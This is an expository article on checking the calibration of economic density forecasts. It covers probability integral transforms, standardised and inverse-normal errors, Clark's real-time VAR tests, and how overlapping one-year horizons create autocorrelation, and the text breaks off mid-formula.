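# Testing density forecast calibration with normalised one-year-ahead errors: mean, variance and autocorrelation tests

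## What a density forecast claims and how the claim can be checked

A density forecast gives a full probability distribution for a quantity not yet observed, such as next year's inflation or economic growth. A point forecast gives only a single number, and an interval forecast gives a range and the probability that the outcome will fall within it. Central banks such as the Bank of England, Norges Bank and Sveriges Riksbank publish density forecasts as fan charts, which show the distribution as bands around a central path. Financial firms use density forecasts to assign probabilities to the future value of a portfolio.

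Anyone who publishes a distribution makes a claim about uncertainty as well as about the likeliest outcome, and later outcomes can count against that claim. One way to check it is to rescale every forecast error by the uncertainty that the forecaster announced beforehand. If the distributions were right, the rescaled errors have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and they show no dependence over time beyond what the length of the forecast creates. Todd Clark (2009), in *Real-Time Density Forecasts from VARs with Stochastic Volatility*, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, tested these properties one by one for forecasts of the US economy. (VARs, or vector autoregressions, are models that forecast several variables jointly from their recent values.)

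### One forecast, then a hundred

Suppose a forecaster announces in January that GDP growth over the coming year will follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2 percent and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. This predictive standard deviation is the forecaster's statement of how large the error is likely to be. The forecast implies a roughly 68 percent chance that growth will be between 0.5 and 3.5 percent, and about a 9 percent chance that the economy will shrink.

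Suppose GDP then falls by 1 percent, which is two predictive standard deviations below the mean. The forecast gave a result that low or lower a probability of about 2.3 percent. An event with that probability happens about once in 44 tries, so the forecast may still be sound. If growth had instead been exactly 2 percent, a rival forecast with the same mean and a standard deviation of 5 would have been equally right about the centre, and one year of data could hardly show which forecast had stated its uncertainty correctly.

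A series of forecasts can be checked even if the means and standard deviations differ every time, because each normal forecast puts 68 percent of its probability within one predictive standard deviation of its mean. Of 100 outcomes, about 68 should therefore fall within that range. If 95 do, the distributions were too wide, and if only 40 do, they were too narrow or were centred in the wrong place. Calibration is this agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician Philip Dawid described it in terms of single events. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30 percent chance, 30 percent of them happen in the long run.

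Clark was motivated by the problem of forecast distributions that are too wide or too narrow. US growth and inflation were far steadier from the mid-1980s than in the 1970s, a change economists call the Great Moderation. Clark argues that a model that assumed constant variance over 1960–2006 would probably have produced distributions for 2007 that were much too wide, while a model fitted to 1985–2008 would probably have produced distributions for 2009 that were too narrow.

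To judge whether the share of outcomes inside the 68 percent range is too far from 68 percent, statisticians start from a null hypothesis, here that the forecast distributions are correct, and compute a p-value. This is the probability, if the null is true, of a result at least as far from expectation as the one observed. With 100 independent forecasts and 80 outcomes inside the range, the p-value is about 1 percent, which most people would take as evidence that the distributions are too wide. With only 10 forecasts, the same 80 percent share would be unremarkable.

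A test has more power with a hundred forecasts than with ten, meaning that it rejects a wrong model more often. Its size is how often it rejects a correct model. A researcher who rejects whenever the p-value is below 5 percent intends a size of 5 percent, but the actual size can differ if the theory behind the p-value leaves something out. Clark calls the p-values for his interval forecasts a rough gauge because the theory treats a model's parameters as known, when he had to estimate them.

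### Why correct forecasts give independent uniform numbers

Counting how often outcomes fall inside one interval wastes information. A forecaster's 68 percent ranges could be right while the 95 percent ranges are badly wrong, and there are infinitely many intervals to check. The forecast distribution also cannot be compared directly with the true one, because even after the event only a single outcome is observed.

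The probability integral transform, or PIT, avoids this problem. It is the probability that the forecast gave to a value at or below the one that occurred. Under the January forecast, growth of 2 percent has a PIT of 0.5, growth of 0.5 percent has a PIT of about 0.16, and the fall of 1 percent has a PIT of about 0.02. The PIT is always between 0 and 1, whatever the units or shape of the forecast distribution.

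If the forecasts are correct, these numbers are uniform, meaning that each stretch of the line from 0 to 1 catches its proportional share. Write $F$ for the predictive distribution function and assume it is continuous and increasing. The PIT is at most $u$ exactly when the outcome $Y$ is at most $F^{-1}(u)$, and if $F$ is right this has probability

$$P(F(Y)\le u)=P(Y\le F^{-1}(u))=F(F^{-1}(u))=u.$$

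The PITs are also independent if the forecaster sees each quarter's outcome before issuing the distribution for the next quarter, and each distribution is correct given everything in the past. The next PIT is then uniform whatever happened this quarter, so a low PIT now does not change the probabilities for the next one.

Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, proved the result for a whole sequence. They wrote the joint density of the outcomes as a product of one-step-ahead densities, each conditional on the past, and changed variables from outcomes to PITs. Each PIT depends only on present and past outcomes, so the matrix of derivatives is triangular and the joint density of the PITs collapses to a product of simple ratios:

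$$\prod_t \frac{f_t(y_t)}{p_t(y_t)},$$

where $f_t$ is the true density and $p_t$ the forecast density. When the two coincide, every ratio is one, and a joint density of one over the whole unit cube belongs to independent uniform variables.

The argument requires one-step-ahead forecasts. A forecaster who issues a year-ahead forecast every quarter issues three more before the outcome of the first is known. The PITs of correct year-ahead forecasts are still uniform, but successive forecasts cover some of the same future quarters, so their errors are correlated.

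### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster can be calibrated without being very useful, as a small simulation in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows. In each round, a number $\mu$ comes from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome then comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. An "ideal" forecaster knows $\mu$ and forecasts exactly that distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores $\mu$ and always forecasts the long-run distribution of outcomes, a normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Over 10,000 rounds, the PIT histograms of both forecasters are essentially flat, but the ideal forecaster's 95 percent ranges are about 3.9 units wide and the climatological forecaster's about 5.5.

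The two forecasters differ in sharpness, the concentration of the predictive distribution. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so one can measure it before any outcome arrives, whereas calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues recommend the sharpest forecasts available among those that are calibrated. A test for independence would not have caught the climatological forecaster either, because $\mu$ is drawn independently in each round of this simulation. In an economy where good and bad years cluster, a forecaster who ignored current conditions in the same way would usually make correlated errors.

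Their simulation also includes a forecaster, taken from earlier work by Hamill, who gives each task at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are centred too high, another's too low, and the third's are too wide. Every forecast is wrong, but the faults offset one another so well that the distribution of the PITs differs from uniform by at most 0.0032 at any point. A flat histogram is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the forecasts to be correct.

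### From Rosenblatt's note to Clark's table

The transformation is older than its use in forecasting. Murray Rosenblatt's 1952 paper *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation* replaced the first of a set of related measurements by its distribution function, the second by its distribution function given the first, and so on. The results are independent uniforms. Rosenblatt wanted them for testing whether a sample came from a hypothesised distribution. With several measurements at once, the standard test statistics behave differently for different hypotheses, but after the transformation one reference distribution serves for all. The measurements can go in any order, and each order gives a different transformation, so Rosenblatt noted that an experimenter might try them all and keep the most agreeable result. In a time series, the calendar fixes the order, which removes that choice.

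Gneiting and colleagues credit Dawid's *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984) and Diebold and colleagues with the proposal to judge forecasters by their PITs. Dawid's approach is called prequential, a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". The forecaster predicts each value before observing it, and the whole run of forecasts is judged at the end. Dawid's slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, add the principle that a forecasting system should be judged only on the forecasts it actually delivered for the outcomes that occurred, not on the theory behind them or on how it might have behaved with other data.

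Diebold and colleagues brought the idea to economists and argued for testing whether a density is correct. A correct density is at least as good as any other for every user, whatever their loss function, but two wrong densities can't be ranked this way. If the true density is a standard normal, for example, one forecast might have the right mean but a standard deviation of 2, and another the right standard deviation but a mean of 1. Someone who needs the mean prefers the first. Someone who needs the average square of the outcome prefers the second, because the true value is 1 and the second forecast gives 2, while the first gives 4.

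They found a test of uniformity alone of little use, because a rejection doesn't show what is wrong with the forecasts. They preferred histograms of the PITs together with correlograms, which plot how strongly values correlate with earlier ones. In one simulation, they generated 8,000 observations from a process whose volatility changes over time and used the first half to estimate the long-run distribution. When they used that distribution as the forecast for every later period, the histogram was almost perfect, but the correlograms clearly showed that the forecasts had missed the swings in volatility.

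Berkowitz (2001), in *Testing Density Forecasts, With Applications to Risk Management*, added a step: applying the inverse of the standard normal distribution function to each PIT, so that correct forecasts yield independent standard normal values. Clark reports that tests on these values have better power than tests of whether the PITs are uniform. Berkowitz combined mean, variance and serial correlation in one test.

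For every model and variable, Clark's table reports the mean and variance of the transformed errors and a coefficient linking each error to the one before, each with its own p-value, along with the p-value of Berkowitz's joint test. This partly addresses the complaint about uninformative rejections. A variance well below one suggests distributions that are too wide, and a mean away from zero suggests bias. By these measures, most of the models improved when Clark added stochastic volatility, which lets the variance of shocks change randomly over time. But the table covers only one-quarter-ahead forecasts. At the one-year horizon, Clark relied on other evidence, mainly interval coverage and a scoring rule, so anyone who applies the three separate tests to year-ahead errors has to allow for the overlap.

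### Forecasting with the data of the day

Dawid's slides also contain the rule "no peeping", which means that the forecast must come before the outcome. This rule is hard to follow with economic data because statistical agencies keep revising past figures. A researcher who runs a model on today's figures for 1984 gives it information that no forecaster had in 1985.

The remedy is to work with vintages, which are data sets as they stood on a given date. Clark took GDP and price data from the Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists, a collection at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia whose vintages reflect what was available around the middle of each quarter. The first vintage Clark used, for the first quarter of 1985, normally ends with data for the last quarter of 1984. Clark used it to estimate the models, then forecast the quarter under way and growth over the four quarters of 1985.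 Clark repeated this with each later vintage until the outcomes reached the third quarter of 2008. This gives 95 one-quarter-ahead forecasts and 92 year-ahead forecasts to check, though the year-ahead forecasts contain only 23 years that do not overlap.

Clark was equally careful with a survey of long-run inflation expectations, treating results published in March as unavailable until the second-quarter vintage. Clark used the final data for unemployment and the federal funds rate, the Federal Reserve's main policy interest rate, because revisions to these are tiny or absent. The choice of vintage affects the width of the forecasts as well as their centre. Clark found that the estimated volatility of growth and inflation followed much the same path in every vintage but at somewhat different levels.

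The evaluator must also decide which estimate counts as the outcome. The latest may be the most accurate, but it can rest on definitions that did not exist when the forecast was made. For example, the headline measure of output has changed since the 1980s from gross national product with fixed price weights to GDP with chained weights, which no forecaster in 1985 could have foreseen. Clark therefore used the second available estimate, which for the last quarter of 1985 normally comes from the vintage of the second quarter of 1986. Another choice would change the errors, and data revisions may explain some of what looks like poor forecasting.

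### Clark's table is not the Clark-West test

The table of separate tests comes from *Real-Time Density Forecasts From Bayesian Vector Autoregressions With Stochastic Volatility* (Clark, 2011), a paper that Todd Clark wrote alone and that is easy to confuse with another of his works. It circulated in 2009, and Clark revised it in 2010 before the *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics* published it in 2011.

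The Clark-West test is for point forecasts and comes from two papers Clark wrote with Kenneth West of the University of Wisconsin. *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis* (Clark and West 2004; journal version 2006) compares a forecast of "no change" with a linear model, using exchange rates as the example. *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* (Clark and West 2005; journal version 2007) extends the method to any pair of nested models, where the larger model becomes the smaller one when some of its parameters are zero.

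The null hypothesis is that both models have the same mean squared error. Even when that is true in principle, the larger model tends to do worse in practice, because it has to estimate parameters that are really zero and so adds noise to its forecasts. Clark and West correct for the noise. With $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ for the forecasts of the smaller and the larger model, they compute for each period

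$$(y-\hat y_1)^2-\left[(y-\hat y_2)^2-(\hat y_1-\hat y_2)^2\right]$$

and test whether the average is above zero. The correction matters a good deal for size. In 48 sets of one-step-ahead simulations, Clark and West found that the uncorrected test, meant to reject a true null 10 percent of the time, had a median actual size below 1 percent. The corrected test came to about 8 percent.

That formula does not use a predictive distribution. *Advances in Forecast Evaluation* (Clark and McCracken, 2011), a survey limited to point forecasts, includes the corrected difference and refers readers elsewhere for density forecasts. If a forecaster doubled every predictive standard deviation and left the means alone, the Clark-West statistic would stay the same, but the variance of the errors divided by those standard deviations would fall to a quarter of its previous value.

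## How a forecast error is normalised

Two methods put forecast errors from different years on one scale. The simpler one uses only the mean and standard deviation of each predictive distribution, and the other uses the whole distribution. Clark's table is based on the second. $z$ stands for the result of either method.

### The two recipes

For the standardised error, take the outcome $y$, subtract the predictive mean $m$ and divide by the predictive standard deviation $s$:

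$$z=\frac{y-m}{s}.$$

For the inverse-normal error, first compute the PIT, $u=F(y)$, where $F$ is the predictive distribution function. Then find the number that a standard normal variable falls at or below with probability $u$:

$$z=\Phi^{-1}(F(y)),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A PIT of 0.5 becomes 0, a PIT of 0.84 becomes about 1, and a PIT of 0.975 becomes 1.96.

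If GDP falls by 1 percent, the standardised error of the January forecast, a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5, is $(-1-2)/1.5=-2$. The PIT is 0.0228, and the inverse normal function turns this into $-2$ as well. The standardised and normalised errors are always equal for a normal forecast with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, because its distribution function is $F(y)=\Phi((y-m)/s)$ and applying $\Phi^{-1}$ gives $(y-m)/s$.

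The second recipe came into forecasting from bank supervision. Berkowitz (1998), in *Evaluating the Forecasts of Risk Models*, wanted to check banks' loss forecasts with as few as 100 observations, and normal errors allow likelihood-ratio tests, which work in samples of that size. Statisticians already had the same two steps, which *Robust estimation in generalized linear models* (2026) traces to a 1996 paper by Dunn and Smyth on regression residuals. Knüppel (2011), in *Evaluating the calibration of multi-step-ahead density forecasts using raw moments*, quotes practical reasons for not stopping at the PIT: there are more tests for normality than for uniformity, and autocorrelation is easier to test in normal data.

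### Where the recipes part

Suppose the forecast is a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal. The standard form of this distribution has a variance of 5/3, so an outcome 4 predictive standard deviations above the mean has a t value of $4\sqrt{5/3}\approx 5.16$. The probability of a t value above 5.16 is about 0.0018. A standard normal variable exceeds 2.91 with the same probability, so the inverse-normal error is 2.9 where the standardised error is 4. Software often defines a t distribution by its scale, which is smaller than its standard deviation. Dividing the errors by the scale would give them a variance of 5/3 instead of 1, even if the forecast distribution were correct.

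| Standardised error | PIT under the t forecast | Inverse-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.873 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.975 | 1.97 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 2.52 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 2.91 |

An outcome at least that far above the mean should occur about once in 560 tries under the t forecast, but about once in 32,000 under a normal forecast with the same standard deviation. Unlike the standardised error, the inverse-normal error takes account of the t forecast's fatter tail.

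If the forecasts are correct, the standardised error has mean 0 and variance 1, because $m$ and $s$ are then the true mean and standard deviation of the outcome given what the forecaster knew. Its distribution has the same shape as the forecast distribution, so it need not be normal. Under a correct t forecast with 5 degrees of freedom, the average fourth power of the standardised errors is 9, compared with 3 under a normal forecast. This roughly doubles the standard error of their sample variance, and extreme values will be common even though the forecasts are correct.

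The inverse-normal error must satisfy a stronger condition. Correct forecasts give it a full standard normal distribution, since

$$P(z\le a)=P(u\le\Phi(a))=\Phi(a)$$

for every $a$. It also exists when the standardised error does not. A Student-t forecast with 2 degrees of freedom has infinite variance, so there is no $s$ to divide by, but its PIT is perfectly ordinary.

Berkowitz showed that, when the forecasts are wrong, the density of the inverse-normal error $z$ is the standard normal density multiplied by $g(y)/f(y)$, the ratio of the true density of the outcome $y$ to the forecast density. If the true distribution has fatter tails than the forecast, the ratio is large far from the centre and $z$ has fatter tails than a normal variable.

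Because the inverse-normal error is sensitive to the forecast's shape, its variance does not measure width alone. Suppose outcomes are normal and the forecaster announces a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and the right mean and standard deviation. The standardised errors have variance 1, but the inverse-normal errors have a variance of about 1.1. It would be wrong to read that figure as a sign of understated uncertainty, because the standard deviation is correct and only the shape is wrong. For Clark's models the difference is probably small, because the forecasts and forecast errors passed simple normality tests in most cases. Computing both variances is generally worthwhile, since a clear gap between them shows that the shape of the forecast matters.

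### Computing the PIT from simulated draws

Many forecasting models have no formula for $F$, so their users simulate the distribution. Clark's procedure repeatedly draws model parameters from the range that the data support, changes in volatility over the coming quarters, and shocks, then calculates the resulting path of the economy. Clark discarded the first 10,000 parameter draws, which might still reflect the starting point, and kept every fifth of the next 50,000. This gives 10,000 possible values for growth over the coming year.

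For a simulated forecast, the probability integral transform (PIT) is the share of simulated values at or below the outcome. If actual growth is $-1$ percent and 228 of 10,000 simulated values are at or below that, the PIT is 0.0228 and the inverse-normal error is $-2$.

*Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (Krüger, Lerch and colleagues, 2016) compares this counting method with several others. One of them, common in applied work, fits a normal distribution using the mean and standard deviation of the draws. For a normal distribution the inverse-normal error equals the standardised error, so computing the PIT this way gives the same result as the first recipe and discards any information in the draws about skewness and tails.

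Another method, which performed particularly well, uses the fact that many models have a simple distribution, often a normal, once their parameters are fixed. The forecaster uses a formula to calculate the probability integral transform (PIT) for each parameter draw, then averages the results. This removes the extra randomness of simulating outcomes, but it doesn't work when no such formula exists, for example when the target is a complicated function of the simulated variables.

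Counting draws is least accurate in the tails, where the errors are of most interest. With 10,000 independent draws, the simulation noise in $z$ has a standard deviation of about 0.01 when the PIT is near one half, but about 0.09 when the true PIT is 0.001. If the outcome lies below every draw, the estimated PIT is exactly 0 and the inverse-normal error is minus infinity; if it lies above every draw, the estimated PIT is 1 and the error is plus infinity. A single infinite error leaves the whole series without a finite mean or variance.

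Even a correct model can produce an infinite error. The outcome is equally likely to have any of the $N+1$ possible ranks among $N$ independent draws, so it falls above or below all of them with probability $2/(N+1)$. Over 92 independent forecasts, the chance of at least one infinite error is about 17 percent with 1,000 draws and about 2 percent with 10,000.

A simple repair is to replace the share $k/N$ with $(k+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$, where $k$ of the $N$ draws are at or below the outcome. Replacing the $\tfrac12$ with a random number between 0 and 1 makes the PIT exactly uniform under a correct forecast. *Randomized Predictive P-values* (2017) describes the same method for outcomes such as counts, where the distribution function rises in jumps and the PIT is set to a random point within the jump.

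Neither repair recovers how extreme the outcome was. With 10,000 draws and the one-half rule, no inverse-normal error can exceed about 3.9, so an outcome ten predictive standard deviations from the mean gets the same error as one just beyond the most extreme draw. The standardised error has no such limit, which is another reason to look at both.

Rounding can make the normalised error infinite even when $F$ has an exact formula. In double-precision arithmetic, a normal PIT rounds to exactly 1 once the outcome is about 8.3 standard deviations above the mean, although it is still distinguishable from 0 at 37 standard deviations below the mean. Computing the upper-tail probability $1-F(y)$ directly and using $z=-\Phi^{-1}(1-F(y))$ avoids the problem for high outcomes.

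The draws must also come from a model fitted without the outcome. Including the outcome pulls the predictive distribution towards it, and *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) shows that the PITs are then biased towards one half. After the second transformation, this bias appears as a variance below one, which a reader could mistake for a sign of overcautious forecasts.

### Predictive standard deviations that leave something out

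The normalised error is only as good as the distribution behind it, and a common mistake is to treat the estimated parameters as if they were the true ones. Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $m(\theta)$ for the forecast they imply and $\sigma^2(\theta)$ for the variance of the shocks that lie ahead. The predictive variance has two parts:

$$s^2=E[\sigma^2(\theta)]+\mathrm{Var}[m(\theta)].$$

The first term is the average variance of the shocks. The second term reflects uncertainty about where the forecast should be centred, and it is zero if the forecaster uses a single best estimate of $\theta$.

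The effect of uncertainty about the coefficients depends on how many there are relative to the data. Clark's simplest VAR has four variables and four lags, so each equation has 17 coefficients, and one version uses only the latest 80 quarters. With least squares, uncertainty about the coefficients would increase the variance of a one-quarter-ahead error by roughly 17/80, or about a fifth. If the forecast variance omits this uncertainty, the normalised errors have a variance of about 1.2 even if the model is otherwise correct. Clark's models use prior information to reduce the uncertainty, and the predictive distribution includes the rest because each simulated path has its own parameter draw. In the preferred models, Clark also simulated future changes in the trends of unemployment and inflation, which matter more at longer horizons.

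Assuming a constant variance can make density forecasts badly calibrated after volatility changes. Suppose growth shocks have a standard deviation of 4 points for ten years and 2 points for the next ten. Fitting a model with one variance to all twenty years gives an estimated variance of about $(16+4)/2=10$. If volatility stays low, the normalised errors have a variance of $4/10=0.4$. If high volatility returns, they have a variance of $16/10=1.6$. If the evaluation period contains equal numbers of low- and high-volatility quarters, the average is 1, so the overall variance looks right even though every forecast density was too wide or too narrow.

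Dropping old data lets $s$ adjust, but slowly. With a 20-year window, the example shows the situation ten years after the change, and the last turbulent quarter stays in the window for another ten years. Stochastic volatility lets $s$ adjust much sooner.

### Which figure counts as the outcome

The numerator also depends on which estimate of the outcome is used. For GDP growth and the GDP price index, Clark followed Romer and Romer (2000) and Faust and Wright (2009) in using the second available estimate. That estimate draws on fuller source data than the first, and using it keeps most later changes of definition out of the forecast error.

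The effect of using the latest figures instead is easy to write down. If $r$ is the revision between the second estimate and the latest one, then for the standardised error

$$z_{\text{latest}}=z_{\text{second}}+\frac{r}{s}.$$

With $s=1.5$, revisions that average $+0.3$ points raise the mean of $z$ by 0.2, so a forecaster who was unbiased for the early figures seems too pessimistic. The variance can rise or fall. Revisions with a standard deviation of 0.75 points that are uncorrelated with the original forecast error would add $(0.75/1.5)^2=0.25$ to the variance. But if the second estimate contained measurement noise that later revisions remove, the revisions tend to offset part of the error, and the variance can fall.

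In any data vintage, the statistical agency has already revised most of the history several times, and only the last few quarters are early estimates. A model fitted to that vintage therefore mainly reflects how revised growth behaves, but the evaluator compares its forecasts with a lightly revised figure. This mismatch alone could give the normalised errors a variance of 1.1 or 0.9 instead of 1.

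Some studies also fit the models to the latest data, which changes $s$ as well as $y$. Clark re-estimated volatility using only the final vintage, ending the sample at different dates, and the estimates agreed with one another much more closely than those from real-time data. The differences between vintages came largely from major revisions of the national accounts. An evaluation on final data would therefore give the forecaster a steadier measure of uncertainty than was available at the time.

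### What estimated parameters do to the p-values

Estimation can distort the test even when every predictive distribution has the right width, because many forecasts may share the same estimation error. West (1996), in *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Ability*, showed how to allow for this in tests on out-of-sample forecast errors, and West and McCracken (1995), in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability*, used the theory to derive simple corrections.

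The simplest case shows the mechanism. A forecaster estimates the mean of a series from $R$ observations and uses that one estimate to forecast the next $P$ values. If the estimate is too high by 0.3, every forecast is too high by 0.3, and averaging over more forecasts will not remove it. With independent shocks of variance $\sigma^2$, the average error has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma^2}{R}=\frac{\sigma^2}{P}\left(1+\frac{P}{R}\right).$$

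The usual test includes only $\sigma^2/P$ in the variance of the mean error. Including parameter uncertainty in $s$ does not solve this, because it makes each error the right size on average but does not remove the component that all the errors share. The variance test has the same weakness. For normal errors, an estimate of $\sigma^2$ that is too low makes all the squared normalised errors too large together, and the test again understates the variance of their mean by a factor of $1+P/R$.

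If the forecaster keeps updating the estimate, the result changes. A run of unexpectedly high outcomes raises the later forecasts, which makes later errors lower and offsets the earlier ones. For the test of a zero mean error in models fitted by least squares, West and McCracken derived these factors:

| How the forecaster estimates | True variance of the average error, relative to the usual formula | Uncorrected test |
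|---|---|---|
| Fixed: one estimate for all forecasts | $1+P/R$ | rejects a correct model too often |
| Recursive: all data to date, starting with $R$ observations | 1 | about right |
| Rolling: always the latest $R$ observations | $1-(P/R)^2/3$ if $P\le R$; $2R/(3P)$ if $P>R$ | rejects too rarely |

The theory was checked on 5,000 artificial series in which each value equals half the previous one plus a normally distributed shock. The tests were meant to reject a true null 5 percent of the time. Under the fixed scheme, with 100 observations for estimation and 25 forecasts, the uncorrected test rejected 8.1 percent of the time and the corrected one 5.8 percent. With 25 observations and 175 forecasts, the rates rose to 52.3 and 9.9 percent. The recursive scheme needed no correction, and its rejection rates stayed between 4.6 and 5.7 percent.

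Clark used the recursive and rolling schemes. For the year-ahead forecasts in the rolling case, $R$ is 80 and $P$ is 92, so the factor is about 0.58, and a nominal 5 percent test of the mean would reject a correct model only about 1 percent of the time. This is a rough indication at best, because the formula is for large samples and unscaled errors and does not cover Clark's priors or changing volatility. Tests for autocorrelation have no simple factor outside special cases, so West and McCracken add extra variables to the regression instead.

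Chen (2011), in *Moment tests for density forecast evaluation*, applied the same correction to a general class of density forecast tests based on the PIT. Without it, the tests could reject correct models far too often out of sample, and far too rarely when the models were checked on the same data used to fit them. Many papers still leave the correction out. Knüppel, for example, sets parameter estimation aside but expects that Chen's formulas could be added to his tests fairly easily.

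Estimation error also led Clark to describe the p-values for interval coverage, which are based on Christoffersen's test, as a rough gauge. Coverage depends on the interval's centre and width, so errors in estimating either can shift the p-value, in a direction that depends on the estimation scheme. These errors are unlikely to change the conclusion when the p-value is 0.000, but a p-value of 0.04 or 0.07 should not be used to settle whether coverage is correct.

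Testing a different hypothesis avoids the need for the correction. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, distinguish West's approach from one that began with Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*. West's theory concerns the model at its true parameter values, rather than the estimated values used to make the forecasts. The other approach treats estimation error as part of what is being tested. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2016), in *Alternative Tests for Correct Specification of Conditional Predictive Densities*, extended this approach to density forecasts. Their null hypothesis is that the distribution the forecaster issued, with parameters estimated from a window of a given length, was correct. Because this hypothesis already includes estimation error, the test does not need to correct for it.

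That null is hard to satisfy. To construct an example where it holds, Rossi and Sekhposyan have to let the mean of the true process shift each period to match the forecaster's latest estimate. A model can also pass with one estimation window length and fail with another. But a central bank that relies on a fan chart needs to know whether the chart it published was right, rather than whether one based on perfect estimates would have been. For surveys of forecasters, this null is the only feasible one, because respondents mix judgement with models they do not disclose, so outsiders cannot compute a correction for estimation error.

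## Autocorrelation: what a one-year horizon creates and what signals a fault

Normalised errors can have a mean of zero and a variance of one and still be predictable from one another. Any such predictability is a fault in one-quarter-ahead forecasts, but some is unavoidable in year-ahead forecasts issued every quarter, so a test has to separate the unavoidable part from the rest.

### The test for one-quarter-ahead errors

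When forecasts one quarter ahead are correct, each normalised error is independent of the one before. Clark tested this by regressing each error on a constant and the error before it,

$$z_t=c+\rho z_{t-1}+u_t,$$

with $\rho=0$ as the null hypothesis. The equation is a first-order autoregression, or AR(1). With 96 independent errors the estimate of $\rho$ has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{96}\approx 0.10$, so a coefficient beyond 0.20 in either direction is significant at the 5 percent level.

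Including a constant in the regression prevents forecast bias from looking like autocorrelation. Suppose every forecast is centred half a predictive standard deviation too high, and the normalised errors are independent with a variance of one. Their average is $-0.5$, and a regression without a constant would give a coefficient of about $0.25/1.25=0.2$. With the constant, the coefficient is close to zero and the bias appears only in the test of the mean.

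Clark also used heteroskedasticity-robust standard errors, which stay valid if the variance of the errors changes over time. A fully correct model would not need them, but they matter in the earlier example of a volatility shift, where the normalised errors have a variance of 0.4 in one decade and 1.6 in another. There, the turbulent decade dominates the estimate of $\rho$, the ordinary formula understates the standard error by about 14 percent, and a nominal 5 percent test rejects uncorrelated errors about 9 percent of the time. Robust standard errors remove most of that distortion, so a rejection is evidence of autocorrelation rather than changing volatility.

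A positive coefficient means that the model adjusts too slowly after an error. If $\rho$ is 0.3 and growth comes in two predictive standard deviations below the mean, the next error will average $-0.6$, so the forecaster should have lowered the next distribution by 0.6 predictive standard deviations. The model may understate how long weak growth tends to last, or it may estimate its trend from so long a sample that the trend adjusts late. A negative coefficient means that the model adjusts too much, because it treats temporary fluctuations as lasting.

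The size of the coefficient matters as well as its p-value, because it determines how much accuracy the forecaster loses. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (Wu and Griffin, 2026) measures accuracy by the log score, the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. It shows that the largest average gain from correcting a forecast equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the distribution of the PIT, given what was known beforehand, and the uniform distribution. For normal errors with a variance of one and an AR(1) coefficient of $\rho$, this is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$. At $\rho=0.3$ the gain is 0.047, so corrected forecasts would give the outcomes about 5 percent more density on average. At 0.6 it is 0.22, or about 25 percent more. Several of Clark's models have coefficients above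 0.5 for the federal funds rate, so their loss of accuracy is large enough to matter.

The regression includes only a one-quarter lag, so it could miss a fault that links errors four quarters apart, such as badly removed seasonal variation. A Ljung-Box test on the first four lags would cover that case, because it adds up the squared autocorrelations and compares the total with what independent data would produce. The regression also detects only dependence in the level of the errors. If a model misses swings in volatility, large errors follow large ones, but their signs may be random. Running the same regression on $z^2$ can reveal that pattern.

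### Why the same regression misleads at one year

Clark's first one-year-ahead forecast covered the four quarters of 1985, and the next one, made a quarter later, covered the second quarter of 1985 to the first quarter of 1986. The two forecasts share three quarters, so a surprise in any of those quarters affects both forecast errors.

The simplest model of growth gives the exact size of the effect. Let quarterly growth, at an annual rate, be a constant plus an independent normal shock $e$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let the forecaster know the constant and $\sigma$, so that the forecasts are correct. Growth over the year is the average of the four quarterly rates, the forecast error is the average of four shocks, and its standard deviation is $\sigma/2$. Indexing each error by the quarter in which its year ends, the normalised error is

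$$z_t=\frac{e_t+e_{t-1}+e_{t-2}+e_{t-3}}{2\sigma}.$$

Errors $k$ quarters apart have $4-k$ shocks in common. Each shared shock contributes $\sigma^2/(4\sigma^2)=1/4$ to their covariance, and since $z$ has a variance of one, the covariance is also the autocorrelation:

$$\rho_1=0.75,\qquad \rho_2=0.50,\qquad \rho_3=0.25,\qquad \rho_4=\rho_5=\dots=0.$$

A single quarterly shock of two standard deviations therefore moves four successive normalised errors by 1 each. The forecaster made no mistake, but on a chart appears to have been wrong for a whole year without noticing.

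If someone runs Clark's regression on 96 such errors, the estimate of $\rho$ will be near 0.75, with a reported standard error of about 0.07. The estimate is then about eleven standard errors from zero, so the test rejects a perfect forecaster almost every time. Robust standard errors do not help, because the autocorrelation is real. The mistake is in the null hypothesis of zero autocorrelation, which even a correct forecaster's errors cannot satisfy at a one-year horizon.

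The general result is that correct forecasts $h$ periods ahead give errors that follow a moving average of order $h-1$, meaning a weighted sum of the current shock and the $h-1$ before it. Knüppel writes it out for any variable that is a linear combination of current and past normal shocks, with weights $b_0, b_1, b_2,\dots$. By the time the outcome arrives, $h$ shocks have occurred that the forecaster could not have known. Only those are in the error, so

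$$z_t=\frac{\sum_{i=0}^{h-1}b_i\,\varepsilon_{t-i}}{\sigma\sqrt{\sum_{i=0}^{h-1}b_i^2}},\qquad
\rho_k=\frac{\sum_{i=0}^{h-1-k}b_i\,b_{i+k}}{\sum_{i=0}^{h-1}b_i^2}\quad(k<h),$$

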